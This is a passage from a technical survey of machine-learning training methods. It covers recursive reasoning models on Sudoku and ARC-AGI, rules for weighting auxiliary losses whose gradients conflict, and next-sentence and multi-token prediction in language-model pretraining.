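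Two simplified models from late 2026 support this reading only in part. *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) replaces the fixed order of computation with a random choice between two layers at each step. The resulting network roughly matched TRM on Sudoku-Extreme and beat it on ARC-AGI-1. When its answer was not graded after each pass, it memorized the Sudoku training puzzles and did poorly on new ones. On mazes, however, it reached 82.9% with a single loss at the end, close to the 85.3% published for TRM.

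That maze baseline is probably too low. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) found that TRM's training data included rotated and reflected mazes whose marked paths broke ties differently from those in the test set. With corrected paths and a slightly modified training recipe, TRM reached about 94.5% at its best.

Glass and colleagues replaced TRM's two states with one state $s$ and one update:

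$$s \leftarrow (1 - a) \odot s + a \odot f_\theta(\text{norm}(s) + x)$$

The rate $a$ differs from channel to channel, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. A channel with $a = 1$ holds only the latest output, while one with $a = 1/49$ averages over many. The answer head reads only the slow channels, and letting it read the fast ones as well lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 86.9%. Without the averaging, the network solved 99.3% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones, even though training still graded every pass. So grading every pass is not enough, and something must also keep the network from fitting each answer too directly.

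| Model | Date | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | ARC-AGI-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | June 2025 | 27 million | 55.0 | 40.3 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | October 2025 | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 44.6 |
| Random Recursive Model | October 2026 | 5–7 million | 87.2 | 47.4 |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model | November 2026 | 5–7 million | 91.2 | 50.0 |

How much extra passes help after training depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, Mohamud and Ravanelli's model scored 45.8% with two passes and 47.4% with 32. On Sudoku-Extreme, the model of Glass and colleagues solved 85.1% of the puzzles with eight passes and 96.7% with 64.

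The ARC-AGI scores also depend on things unrelated to drafts. HRM trains on each puzzle's example pairs beforehand and learns a code for that puzzle. When solving the puzzle, it doesn't receive the pairs and needs the code to apply the right rule. TRM works the same way, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero with a blank or random code. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32%.

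### Refinement or repeated guessing?

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM's loss on Sudoku declines gradually only when averaged over puzzles. On a single hard puzzle, the loss typically drops at first, stays level for many passes and then falls suddenly to zero, or never does. If each pass improved the answer a little, the loss on a single puzzle should decline gradually too. The average can decline gradually without this. For example, if each pass solves another tenth of the puzzles, the average loss falls steadily even though no single puzzle improves steadily.

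Ren and Liu traced many failures to false fixed points, states where the network settles on a wrong answer. These answers break relatively few Sudoku rules, and small changes make them worse. The network also failed on some very easy puzzles. On grids with one row or even one cell missing, it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed to fill in a single blank. Ren and Liu attribute this to the blocked gradients, because every pass is trained to solve a very hard puzzle outright and the network gets little training in leaving a finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. Also giving the network more attempts, by varying the inputs and using different versions of the model, raised it to 96.9%.

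They conclude that HRM appears to guess instead of reason. The evidence for repeated attempts is good, and Mohamud and Ravanelli add to it by running their own model 100 times per puzzle with random noise in its state, then using the head that judges correctness to choose among the answers. On a sample of 1,000 Sudokus, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 99.5% without retraining, so most of the failures came from the model getting stuck. But "guessing" is too weak a word for a network that finds the one valid grid within a few dozen attempts, and the result may not extend to other tasks. On ARC-AGI, Wang, Li and colleagues observed that HRM's drafts changed in small, fairly consistent steps.

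Another remedy is to train for stability directly. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) added auxiliary losses that push the hidden state toward a stable equilibrium, and its 5-million-parameter model solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. However, a stable answer can still be wrong, because false fixed points are also stable.

### What the drafts tell a reader

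A person can read every draft because it has the same form as the final answer. A heatmap can also show uncertainty, such as two peaks when the network hasn't distinguished the left leg from the right. But a draft doesn't correspond to a named step in the computation, as a transcript does in speech translation. If a Sudoku cell changes from 4 to 7 between passes, the drafts look the same whether the network found a contradiction, tried another candidate or jumped to a different grid. Wang, Li and colleagues decoded HRM's drafts and thought its behavior on Sudoku resembled a search with backtracking, but they left open what algorithm it runs.

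The drafts also give only a rough idea of progress on any one puzzle. A nearly correct grid that hasn't changed for several passes may be one pass from the solution or permanently stuck. The head that estimates whether the answer is correct is more useful for telling these two cases apart.

TRM carries an answer state $y$ and a second state $z$ from each draft to the next. The answer state decodes into a grid, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that $z$ does not, and compares its role to that of a written chain of thought. When TRM carried only one combined state, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Because each pass starts from both states, someone who reads every draft still hasn't seen everything the next pass starts from. To measure how much the draft itself matters, one could replace $y$ with the encoding of a different grid, leave $z$ unchanged, and check whether the next answer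 follows the replacement.

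## How should auxiliary losses be weighted when their gradients conflict with the main one?

Each training step moves the shared trunk against the combined gradient $g_{\text{main}} + \lambda g_{\text{aux}}$, so a very large weight $\lambda$ trains the trunk almost entirely for the auxiliary task. Engineers usually try several fixed values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the best main-task accuracy on held-out data. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many rules that set the weights automatically during training, but two large comparisons in 2022 found that these rules did no better than a carefully tuned sum of losses.

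### Loss scales

The size of a loss depends on its units, so a weight of 1 is not neutral. If an auxiliary head predicts distances and its loss is the squared error, measuring in millimeters instead of meters multiplies each error by a thousand, and the loss and its gradient by a million, although the task is the same. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, found that the performance of a network for street scenes was very sensitive to the weights. In one sweep of fixed weights, its depth error ranged from 0.573 to 0.664 pixels, and even weights close to the best ones made performance on one of the tasks worse.

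*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of scale with two artificial tasks that were statistically alike except that one had outputs 100 times larger. Because the errors were squared, its loss was about 10,000 times larger. When the two losses were weighted equally, the task with larger outputs kept the network from learning the other.

### Gradient conflict

Even with well-matched scales, two losses can pull the trunk in different directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

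$$\cos \phi = \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{aux}}}{\|g_{\text{main}}\| \, \|g_{\text{aux}}\|} < 0$$

Suppose the trunk has only two weights, the main gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the auxiliary gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Their cosine is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, about $-0.71$, so they conflict. A small step of size $\eta$ against an update vector $d$ changes each task's loss by about $-\eta \, (g \cdot d)$, where $g$ is that task's gradient, so the dot product measures first-order progress on the task. The plain sum of the two gradients is $(0, 1)$. Its dot product with the main gradient is zero, so the step makes no first-order progress on the main task.

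A smaller weight fixes this. With weight $\lambda$ the update is $(1 - \lambda, \lambda)$, which makes progress of $1 - \lambda$ on the main task and $2\lambda - 1$ on the auxiliary task. Both losses fall for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75, for example, the update is $(0.25, 0.75)$, which makes progress of 0.25 on the main task and 0.5 on the auxiliary task.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause harm when they also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly along the step. They call this combination the "tragic triad". The larger gradient dominates the update, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than one would predict from the gradients. They don't claim that conflict alone is harmful, since the summed gradient still gives the right direction for lowering the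 summed loss.

### Rules for setting the weights

Uncertainty weighting, the method of Kendall and colleagues, makes the weights trainable. Each task $i$ gets a noise level $\sigma_i$, and for tasks that predict continuous quantities the objective is

$$L = \sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right)$$

Increasing $\sigma_i$ lowers the first term but raises the logarithmic term. For a fixed $L_i$, their sum is smallest when $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$, which gives the task a weight of $1/(2L_i)$, so a change in the loss's units cancels out. In the street-scene sweep, learned weights reduced the depth error to 0.533 pixels, lower than any of the fixed weights in the grid. However, the weights grow as the losses shrink, and Chen and colleagues found on their artificial tasks that this soon raised the effective learning rate so much that training deteriorated. The rule may also suit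 auxiliary losses poorly, because it gives more weight to tasks that the network predicts accurately, whether or not they help the main task.

GradNorm balances the sizes of the gradients instead. Let $G_i$ be the length of task $i$'s weighted gradient at the last shared layer and $\bar{G}$ the average over tasks. Let $r_i$ be the fraction of its initial loss that task $i$ still has, divided by the average of that fraction over all tasks. A high $r_i$ means that the task is learning slowly. GradNorm adjusts the weights to minimize

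$$\sum_i \left| G_i - \bar{G} \, r_i^{\alpha} \right|$$

and then rescales them so that they add up to the number of tasks. A larger $\alpha$ gives slow tasks a bigger push, and $\alpha = 0$ makes all the gradients equally long. On a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm lowered the error in outlining objects from 70.1 with equal weights to 67.8, and it also improved the estimates of depth and surface direction. Fixed weights derived from GradNorm did about as well, with an outlining error of 67.5.

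PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes the directions of conflicting gradients. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2} \, g_j \quad \text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0$$

In the example, the main gradient becomes $(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the auxiliary gradient becomes $(-1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)$. Their sum is $(0.5, 1.5)$, which makes progress of 0.5 on the main task. With more than two tasks, PCGrad goes through the pairs in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this randomness is important for good results, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may therefore not always be correct.

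Minimum-norm methods look for an update that improves every task. Sener and Koltun introduced the best-known one, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep multitask learning in 2018. It averages the gradients with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, chosen to make the average as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

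In the example, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the update $(0.2, 0.4)$ makes progress of 0.2 on each task. When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average is zero and training stops. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that neither loss need be at a minimum there. This is a serious drawback for a system with one main task, because conflict with the auxiliary loss could halt training while the main loss could still fall.

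Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays closer to the average gradient $\bar{g}$. Among all updates within a set distance of it, CAGrad chooses the one that makes the most progress on the task that gains least:

$$\max_d \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - \bar{g}\| \leq c \, \|\bar{g}\|$$

Here $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and $c = 0$ gives the plain average. In the example, $\bar{g}$ is $(0, 0.5)$, and $c = 0.5$ gives the update $(0.25, 0.5)$.

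The table compares the rules on this one step. The last column gives the fixed $\lambda$ that would produce an update in the same direction.

| Rule | Update | Progress on main task | Progress on auxiliary task | Equivalent $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GradNorm, $\alpha = 0$ | (0.34, 0.83) | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
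| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Main gradient only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With two tasks, each of these updates is a weighted sum of the original gradients, so a suitable $\lambda$ and step size could reproduce any single step. To do something a fixed weight cannot, an automatic rule needs an equivalent $\lambda$ that changes during training or differs between parts of the network.

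### When only the main task counts

Most of these rules treat the tasks as equals, whereas an auxiliary loss is useful only if it helps the main task. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, designed a rule for this asymmetric case. It uses the auxiliary gradient only while it agrees with the main one:

$$d = g_{\text{main}} + g_{\text{aux}} \cdot \max(0, \cos \phi)$$

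Most of their experiments use a simpler on-off version, which adds the whole auxiliary gradient when the cosine isn't negative and ignores it otherwise. In the running example the cosine is negative, so the trunk follows $(1, 0)$ alone and the auxiliary loss rises.

Whether an auxiliary loss helps can change during training. Suppose the main loss is $(\theta - 10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both gradients push $\theta$ upward, so the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta = 5$, they push in opposite directions, so the rule from Du and colleagues switches the auxiliary loss off. They proved that with small enough steps the rule converges to a solution of the main task, but it may converge more slowly than training on the main task alone.

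In one experiment, the main task was to recognize upright handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognize rotated ones. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the main task's error was 2.15% when trained alone, 2.36% with the two losses simply added and 2.10% with the on-off rule. At 135 degrees, the errors were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%. The rule prevented only part of the harm at 135 degrees, and its small gain over training alone at 45 degrees is within the variation between runs. Du and colleagues compared the rule with an auxiliary weight of 1, but not with a range of smaller weights.

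The rule was more useful for training agents to play games. In one experiment, an agent learned the Atari game Breakout with an auxiliary loss that penalized it for departing from the choices of a half-trained teacher. With a constant weight on that loss, the agent learned quickly but leveled off below an agent trained without the teacher. With a version of the rule that permanently switched off the auxiliary loss once the cosine fell below a threshold, the agent learned quickly and kept improving. In a simpler grid game with a perfect teacher, however, the rule did worse than adding the two losses. Gradients estimated from a few examples are noisy, so the rule sometimes dropped the auxiliary loss when it would have helped.

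*Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) argues that the most useful auxiliary labels should give a cosine similarity between 0 and 1 between the auxiliary and main gradients. At exactly 1, the auxiliary gradient only lengthens the main gradient's step, as a higher learning rate would.

### Do specialized optimizers beat fixed weights?

Early results for specialized optimizers were impressive. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Yu and colleagues reported that a single network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller version and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a single network failed on at least half of the tasks.

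Kurin and colleagues repeated such comparisons in 2022, tuning the plain sum as carefully as the specialized optimizers. They kept all the weights at 1 but added ordinary regularization, such as dropout and a penalty on large network weights. For the robot tasks, they also changed how they normalized rewards and stored more past experience for training. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces in CelebA, street scenes or the robot tasks. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the face data, because it computes a separate gradient for each attribute. On the 50 robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or a third method.

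To explain the earlier results, Kurin and colleagues removed all regularization from the face experiment. The model trained on the plain sum of losses then began to overfit sooner than the models trained with specialized optimizers, but stopping its training early was enough to match their performance. Kurin and colleagues concluded that these optimizers act partly as regularizers, for example because they can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum.

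Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, used a different baseline, tuned fixed weights. They trained small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and set the weights through the share of training examples from each language. For each language pair, they did 54 training runs, covering nine shares and six learning rates. Together these runs traced out a Pareto front, the set of solutions where no task can improve without another getting worse. MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods all reached this front but did not go beyond it. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods hardly changed during training, so using them was in effect the same as choosing a fixed weight.

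Fixed weights did better than the specialized methods with French and Romanian, where French had 41 million training sentences and Romanian only about 610,000. A split of about 30% to 70% gave the best results on both languages at once, while the specialized methods stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse on new sentences. The specialized methods were also slow, with MGDA cutting training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A network four times as deep ran at 5.5 steps per second with fixed weights and improved both translations.

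Xin and colleagues also showed how weak baselines can create the appearance of progress. Published error rates for MGDA alone on the face data range from 8.25% to 10.82%, a far wider spread than the gaps between methods in any one careful comparison. In their own tests, the plain sum had an error of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%. Switching among only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show whether a method's advantage is real.

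The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the weights need tuning. On street scenes, where the loss for outlining objects is about ten times the loss for depth, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, while Xin and colleagues found that most of the best solutions gave the outlining loss a weight below 0.2. Part of the difference may come from how the studies chose a final network. Kurin and colleagues could pick a different point in training for each measure of accuracy, which can hide a trade-off between tasks that would appear if one network had to do both.

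### Limits of fixed weights, and newer methods

In theory, fixed weights can reach the whole front when the losses are convex, but neural network losses are not. A weighted sum can then miss solutions where the front is not convex. Weighted Chebyshev methods avoid this limitation by minimizing the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. In *DeepMTL2R* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), one such method was among the two best of six on a web-search ranking task. The tuning results from 2022 suggest that the limitation mattered little on the tasks tested, but it may still matter on others.

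A more practical objection to tuning the weights is that the search grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that distinguish good fixed weights from bad ones early in training. In 19 runs with different weights on street scenes, the best runs had weighted gradients of similar length and a low condition number, which approaches 1 when those gradients are equally long and perpendicular. The cosine between gradients did not separate good weights from bad ones, since multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change its gradient's direction. AutoScale therefore adjusts the weights during the first fifth of training to improve one of the informative measures, then keeps them fixed.

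The table shows the average percentage change in performance relative to a separate network for each task. Positive numbers are better.

| Method | Driving scenes (nuScenes) | Street scenes (CityScapes) | Indoor scenes (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.1 | −10.6 | −1.0 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | +0.4 | +1.4 | +6.7 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −1.0 | −5.7 | +3.1 |
| GradNorm | −1.1 | −12.1 | −1.0 |
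| PCGrad | −4.4 | −10.1 | +1.0 |
| MGDA | −5.6 | −22.9 | −0.1 |
| AutoScale (low condition number) | +0.4 | 0.0 | +5.7 |

These results support Xin and colleagues' view that the weights need tuning. Equal weights did badly on street scenes, and the best weights found by search ranked first on all three datasets. But some newer optimizers came close, such as FairGrad, which scored +6.4 on indoor scenes.

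In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), Hoang, Zhao and colleagues give a better reason to use gradient methods. They trained language models on eight languages and found that conflicts between the languages' gradients were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or the latest. They applied MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad separately to each block of the network's weights, so the balance between languages can differ from block to block. A single set of loss weights can't do this. Across four models, average scores on the eight languages rose by 1.6 to 2.9 points over ordinary training, and by 0.8 to 1.8 points over training with balanced batches.

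That comparison did not include a sweep of fixed language weights. The gains may also come partly from regularization. Ordinary training lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 63.4 to 62.0, while the localized methods raised it to about 64, so much of their advantage on that model came from avoiding damage to what it already knew.

A single training run can also replace the search over weights. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) draws random loss weights for every batch and also feeds them to the network's later layers as an input. After training, changing the input weights changes the balance between tasks without retraining. The paper reports better results than both standard training and specialized multitask methods, with about as much computation as ordinary training. For an auxiliary loss, an engineer could then choose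 the weights that give the best main-task accuracy on held-out data.

### When to drop or fade out an auxiliary loss

A negative cosine predicts that a small step along the auxiliary gradient will raise the main loss. It is a much weaker predictor of final accuracy, because a step that raises the loss now can still build features that are useful later. The cosine can also indicate whether two tasks are related. When Du and colleagues trained a network to recognize pairs of image categories, the cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two breeds of sled dog, and mostly negative for dissimilar pairs, such as a traffic light and a python. Joint training also reduced accuracy for the dissimilar pairs.

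The amount of gradient conflict is a poor guide to how much an optimizer will help. In the experiments of Hoang and colleagues, gradients conflicted often and severely in Llama-3-8B but only occasionally in Qwen3-8B. Yet the localized methods improved on balanced batches by similar amounts, 0.9 to 1.6 points in Llama and 1.1 to 1.4 points in Qwen.

Engineers should therefore decide whether to keep an auxiliary loss by its effect on main-task accuracy. They can train with $\lambda = 0$ and with several positive weights spaced by factors of about three to ten, tuning the learning rate and regularization equally carefully each time. If no positive weight beats zero on held-out data, the auxiliary loss isn't helping the main task. If a positive weight speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy, as the half-trained teacher did in Breakout, fading the weight to zero can keep the early benefit.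 Wang and colleagues faded out the loss on their early image classifier.

Fading out an auxiliary loss can make the intermediate output less accurate, which matters when people need to read it. Once the loss weight reaches zero, the auxiliary head stops learning while the trunk beneath it keeps changing. A stop-gradient between the trunk and the head avoids this, because the head can keep learning without affecting the main task.

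## What do auxiliary objectives add to language-model pretraining?

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict hidden or upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large collection of text. The text itself provides the labels, so an auxiliary loss needs more computation but no human annotation. BERT, an influential model from 2018, also learned to judge whether two passages belonged together, but later work found this task to be of little use. Many large models now use multi-token prediction instead, in which extra heads predict tokens beyond the next one. These heads speed up text generation considerably, but their effect on accuracy varies with the task and the model.

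### Next-sentence prediction

*BERT* (2018) describes a network trained mainly to predict a selected 15% of the tokens in a text, most of which are hidden from it. An auxiliary head also predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text. In half of the training pairs it did, and in the rest the second passage came from a random place in the corpus. This auxiliary task was meant to help with tasks that relate two sentences. Removing its loss lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 84.9% on judging whether a sentence answers a question, but lowered scores on four other tasks by at most 0.6 points.

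A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT didn't need this loss. When they dropped the next-sentence task and retrained BERT on continuous text from single documents, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 65.6% on school reading-comprehension questions and from 84.0% to 84.7% on judging whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that BERT's designers had kept the paired input when they tested removing the loss, so the network still read many pairs of unrelated passages. *RoBERTa*'s comparison changed both the loss and the input format, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

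Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, suggested that BERT's next-sentence prediction adds little because the network can solve it by recognizing topics, which it already learns about by filling in hidden words. A random passage usually has a different topic, so the network can recognize it from its vocabulary without following how one passage leads to the next. BERT's accuracy of 97% to 98% on the task also suggests that it was too easy. Lan and colleagues replaced it with sentence-order prediction, in which the network sees two consecutive passages and decides whether someone has swapped them. Both passages have the same topic, so the network can't use topic to find the answer.

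| Auxiliary loss | Accuracy on next-sentence task (%) | Accuracy on order task (%) | Average on five later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The network trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at detecting swapped passages, which supports the explanation. Similarly, a broad group label at the last layer of an image classifier made little difference because the exact class already implied it. Both sentence tasks have fallen out of use. Most current language models process text from left to right, and their main loss is on the next token.

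### Parallel heads and sequential modules

Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, and let $p_t^{(0)}$ be the probabilities that the main head assigns to the token after it. With $K$ extra heads, the objective for multi-token prediction is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_t^{(0)}(x_{t+1}) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L^{(k)}, \qquad L^{(k)} = -\sum_t \log p_t^{(k)}(x_{t+k+1})$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, and $L^{(k)}$ is the auxiliary loss of extra head $k$, which predicts the token $k$ places after the next token. For example, after "The capital of France", the main head should predict "is" and the first extra head should predict "Paris".

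Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached the heads in parallel. Each head has one transformer layer that reads the same hidden state from the trunk, and all heads share the final matrix that converts their outputs into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Storing every head's scores at once would take a lot of memory, so the training code processes one head at a time, adding its gradient to a running total at the trunk and discarding its scores before starting the next.

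Parallel heads can't take each other's choices into account. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the main head might choose "New" while the first extra head favors "Angeles". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) avoids this with sequential modules:

$$h_t^{(k)} = \text{Block}_k\!\left( M_k \left[ h_t^{(k-1)} ;\, e(x_{t+k}) \right] \right)$$

Module $k$ joins the previous module's hidden state to $e(x_{t+k})$, the vector for the token just before the one it predicts. It multiplies the result by a matrix $M_k$ and passes the product through one transformer layer. During training, $x_{t+k}$ is the correct token from the text, so a module that receives "New" can learn to predict "York".

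Sequential modules have become common. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that adopted them. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists more recent ones, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3, MiniMax-M2, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3.

### Faster text generation

Engineers can delete the extra heads after training, as GoogLeNet's designers did with their early classifiers. They can also keep them for speculative decoding, a way of generating text faster. An ordinary language model runs the whole network once for every token. In speculative decoding, the model instead works as follows:

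1. The extra heads draft the next few tokens.
2. The full network processes the whole draft in one pass, which gives its own next-token prediction at every position.
3. The model keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, and puts a token from the main head in its place.

Checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than generating one, at least when the model serves few users at a time. If the check accepts draft token $i$ with probability $a_i$ once it has accepted all the earlier ones, the expected number of tokens per pass is

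$$1 + \sum_{d=1}^{K} \prod_{i=1}^{d} a_i$$

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model accepts 80% to 90% of the tokens from its one extra module. At that rate, the formula gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass, which agrees with the measured speedup of 1.8 times. Gloeckle's 7-billion-parameter model, with three extra heads, accepted an average of 2.5 of every three drafted tokens on code and ran 3.0 times as fast, compared with 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text.

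The drafts predict later text and do not explain why the model produces the next token. If a parallel head drafts "Paris" after "The capital of France", the draft shows only what the trunk's hidden state contains, not why the model wrote "is". A transcript from a side head has the same limitation. Speculative decoding doesn't change this, because the main head checks every draft. A draft from a sequential module is weaker evidence about the trunk, because the module also receives the word "is".

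### Accuracy gains and losses

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on code. To keep parameter counts equal between the models they compared, they removed one layer from the trunk for each layer they added as an extra head. Multi-token prediction made the small models worse but improved the large ones. With it, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises.

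The best number of tokens to predict depended on the data. With 7 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, predicting four tokens at each position raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8%, while predicting eight raised it only to 30.7%. On introductory problems from APPS, another collection, predicting four tokens lowered the score from 2.8% to 1.6%. Longer training reduced the benefit. After a trillion tokens, the gain on MBPP was 2.4 points, and the first-attempt score on HumanEval was no better than with ordinary training.

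The results on ordinary language were weaker. On six standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens did as well as the next-token model, and one that predicted four did slightly worse. On grade-school math problems, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion. Multi-token prediction improved summaries at both stages, but by less after 500 billion tokens.

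Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that the extra losses put more weight on consequential choices. Suppose a text is easy to predict except at one point, where the writer takes one of several directions, and the tokens that follow are hard to predict until that choice is known. If the model predicts three tokens at each position, six predictions made before the choice depend on it: three from the last token before it, two from the second-last and one from the third-last. An ordinary token is the target of only three predictions. In general, with $n$ predictions per position, a choice has a weight of $n(n+1)/2$ and an ordinary token a weight of $n$.

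They make the same argument with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let $U$ be the next token and $V$ the one after it, and let $I(U;V)$ be the information the two share. Then

$$H(U) = I(U;V) + H(U \mid V)$$

$$H(U) + H(V) = 2\,I(U;V) + H(U \mid V) + H(V \mid U)$$

The first line corresponds to next-token training and the second to predicting two tokens. The last term, $H(V \mid U)$, appears again when the model predicts $V$ from the next position, so the paper sets it aside. The remaining terms differ from next-token training only in counting twice the information that $U$ and $V$ share, which puts more weight on what the next token reveals about the text after it.

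An experiment with small models gives some evidence that predicting more than the next token helps a network learn to use earlier text. The models had to complete invented two-token names that had already appeared in a story. Training to predict the next two tokens greatly improved this ability in models of up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million, where next-token training was enough to teach it.

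*KORMo* (2025) decided against multi-token prediction for its Korean-English language model after a small trial. A 1.33-billion-parameter test model trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text averaged 43.38% with next-token training and 41.35% with DeepSeek-style multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction lowered accuracy from 65.24% to 49.12% on easy science questions and from 70.24% to 61.53% on questions about everyday physical situations, but raised it from 23.0% to 27.6% on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions.

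The KORMo team attributes the lower average to the small model and limited data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Teoh trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about half as much text and saw only a small drop. Multi-token prediction lowered that model's accuracy on the easy science questions from 71.17% to 70.75%. Some other difference in the training setup probably contributed to KORMo's large drops in score.

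### Self-distillation and a noisy residual

Teoh found a more specific problem by splitting the gradient of the extra losses into two parts. Consider one token in the training text and three vectors with an entry for every token in the vocabulary:

- $p$ holds the probabilities that extra head $k$ gives, $k$ positions early.
- $q$ holds the probabilities that the main head gives for the same token later, when it has seen all the text before it.
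- $x$ is 1 for the token that actually occurs and 0 for all others.

Both heads compute their scores by multiplying a hidden state by the same matrix $W$ and then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is $p - x$, so its gradient with respect to the extra head's hidden state is $W^\top(p - x)$. Adding and subtracting $q$ gives

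$$W^\top (p - x) = \underbrace{W^\top (p - q)}_{\text{self-distillation}} + \underbrace{W^\top (q - x)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The first part trains the extra head to match the main head. It is exactly the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log q_i - \sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

With a stop-gradient on $q$, the first sum is constant. The second is the usual loss with $q$ in place of $x$, so its gradient with respect to the scores is $p - q$. This training is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own predictions. It also suits speculative decoding, which accepts a draft only if it agrees well enough with the main head.

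A small example shows why the residual is noisy. Suppose only tokens A and B are possible, and the extra head gives A a probability of 0.5 while the main head later gives it 0.7. For token A, the self-distillation part is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$ whichever token occurs. The residual is $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$ if A occurs and $0.7 - 0 = 0.7$ if B occurs. If A occurs 70% of the time, the residual averages zero, but on any single example it is larger in magnitude than the self-distillation part.

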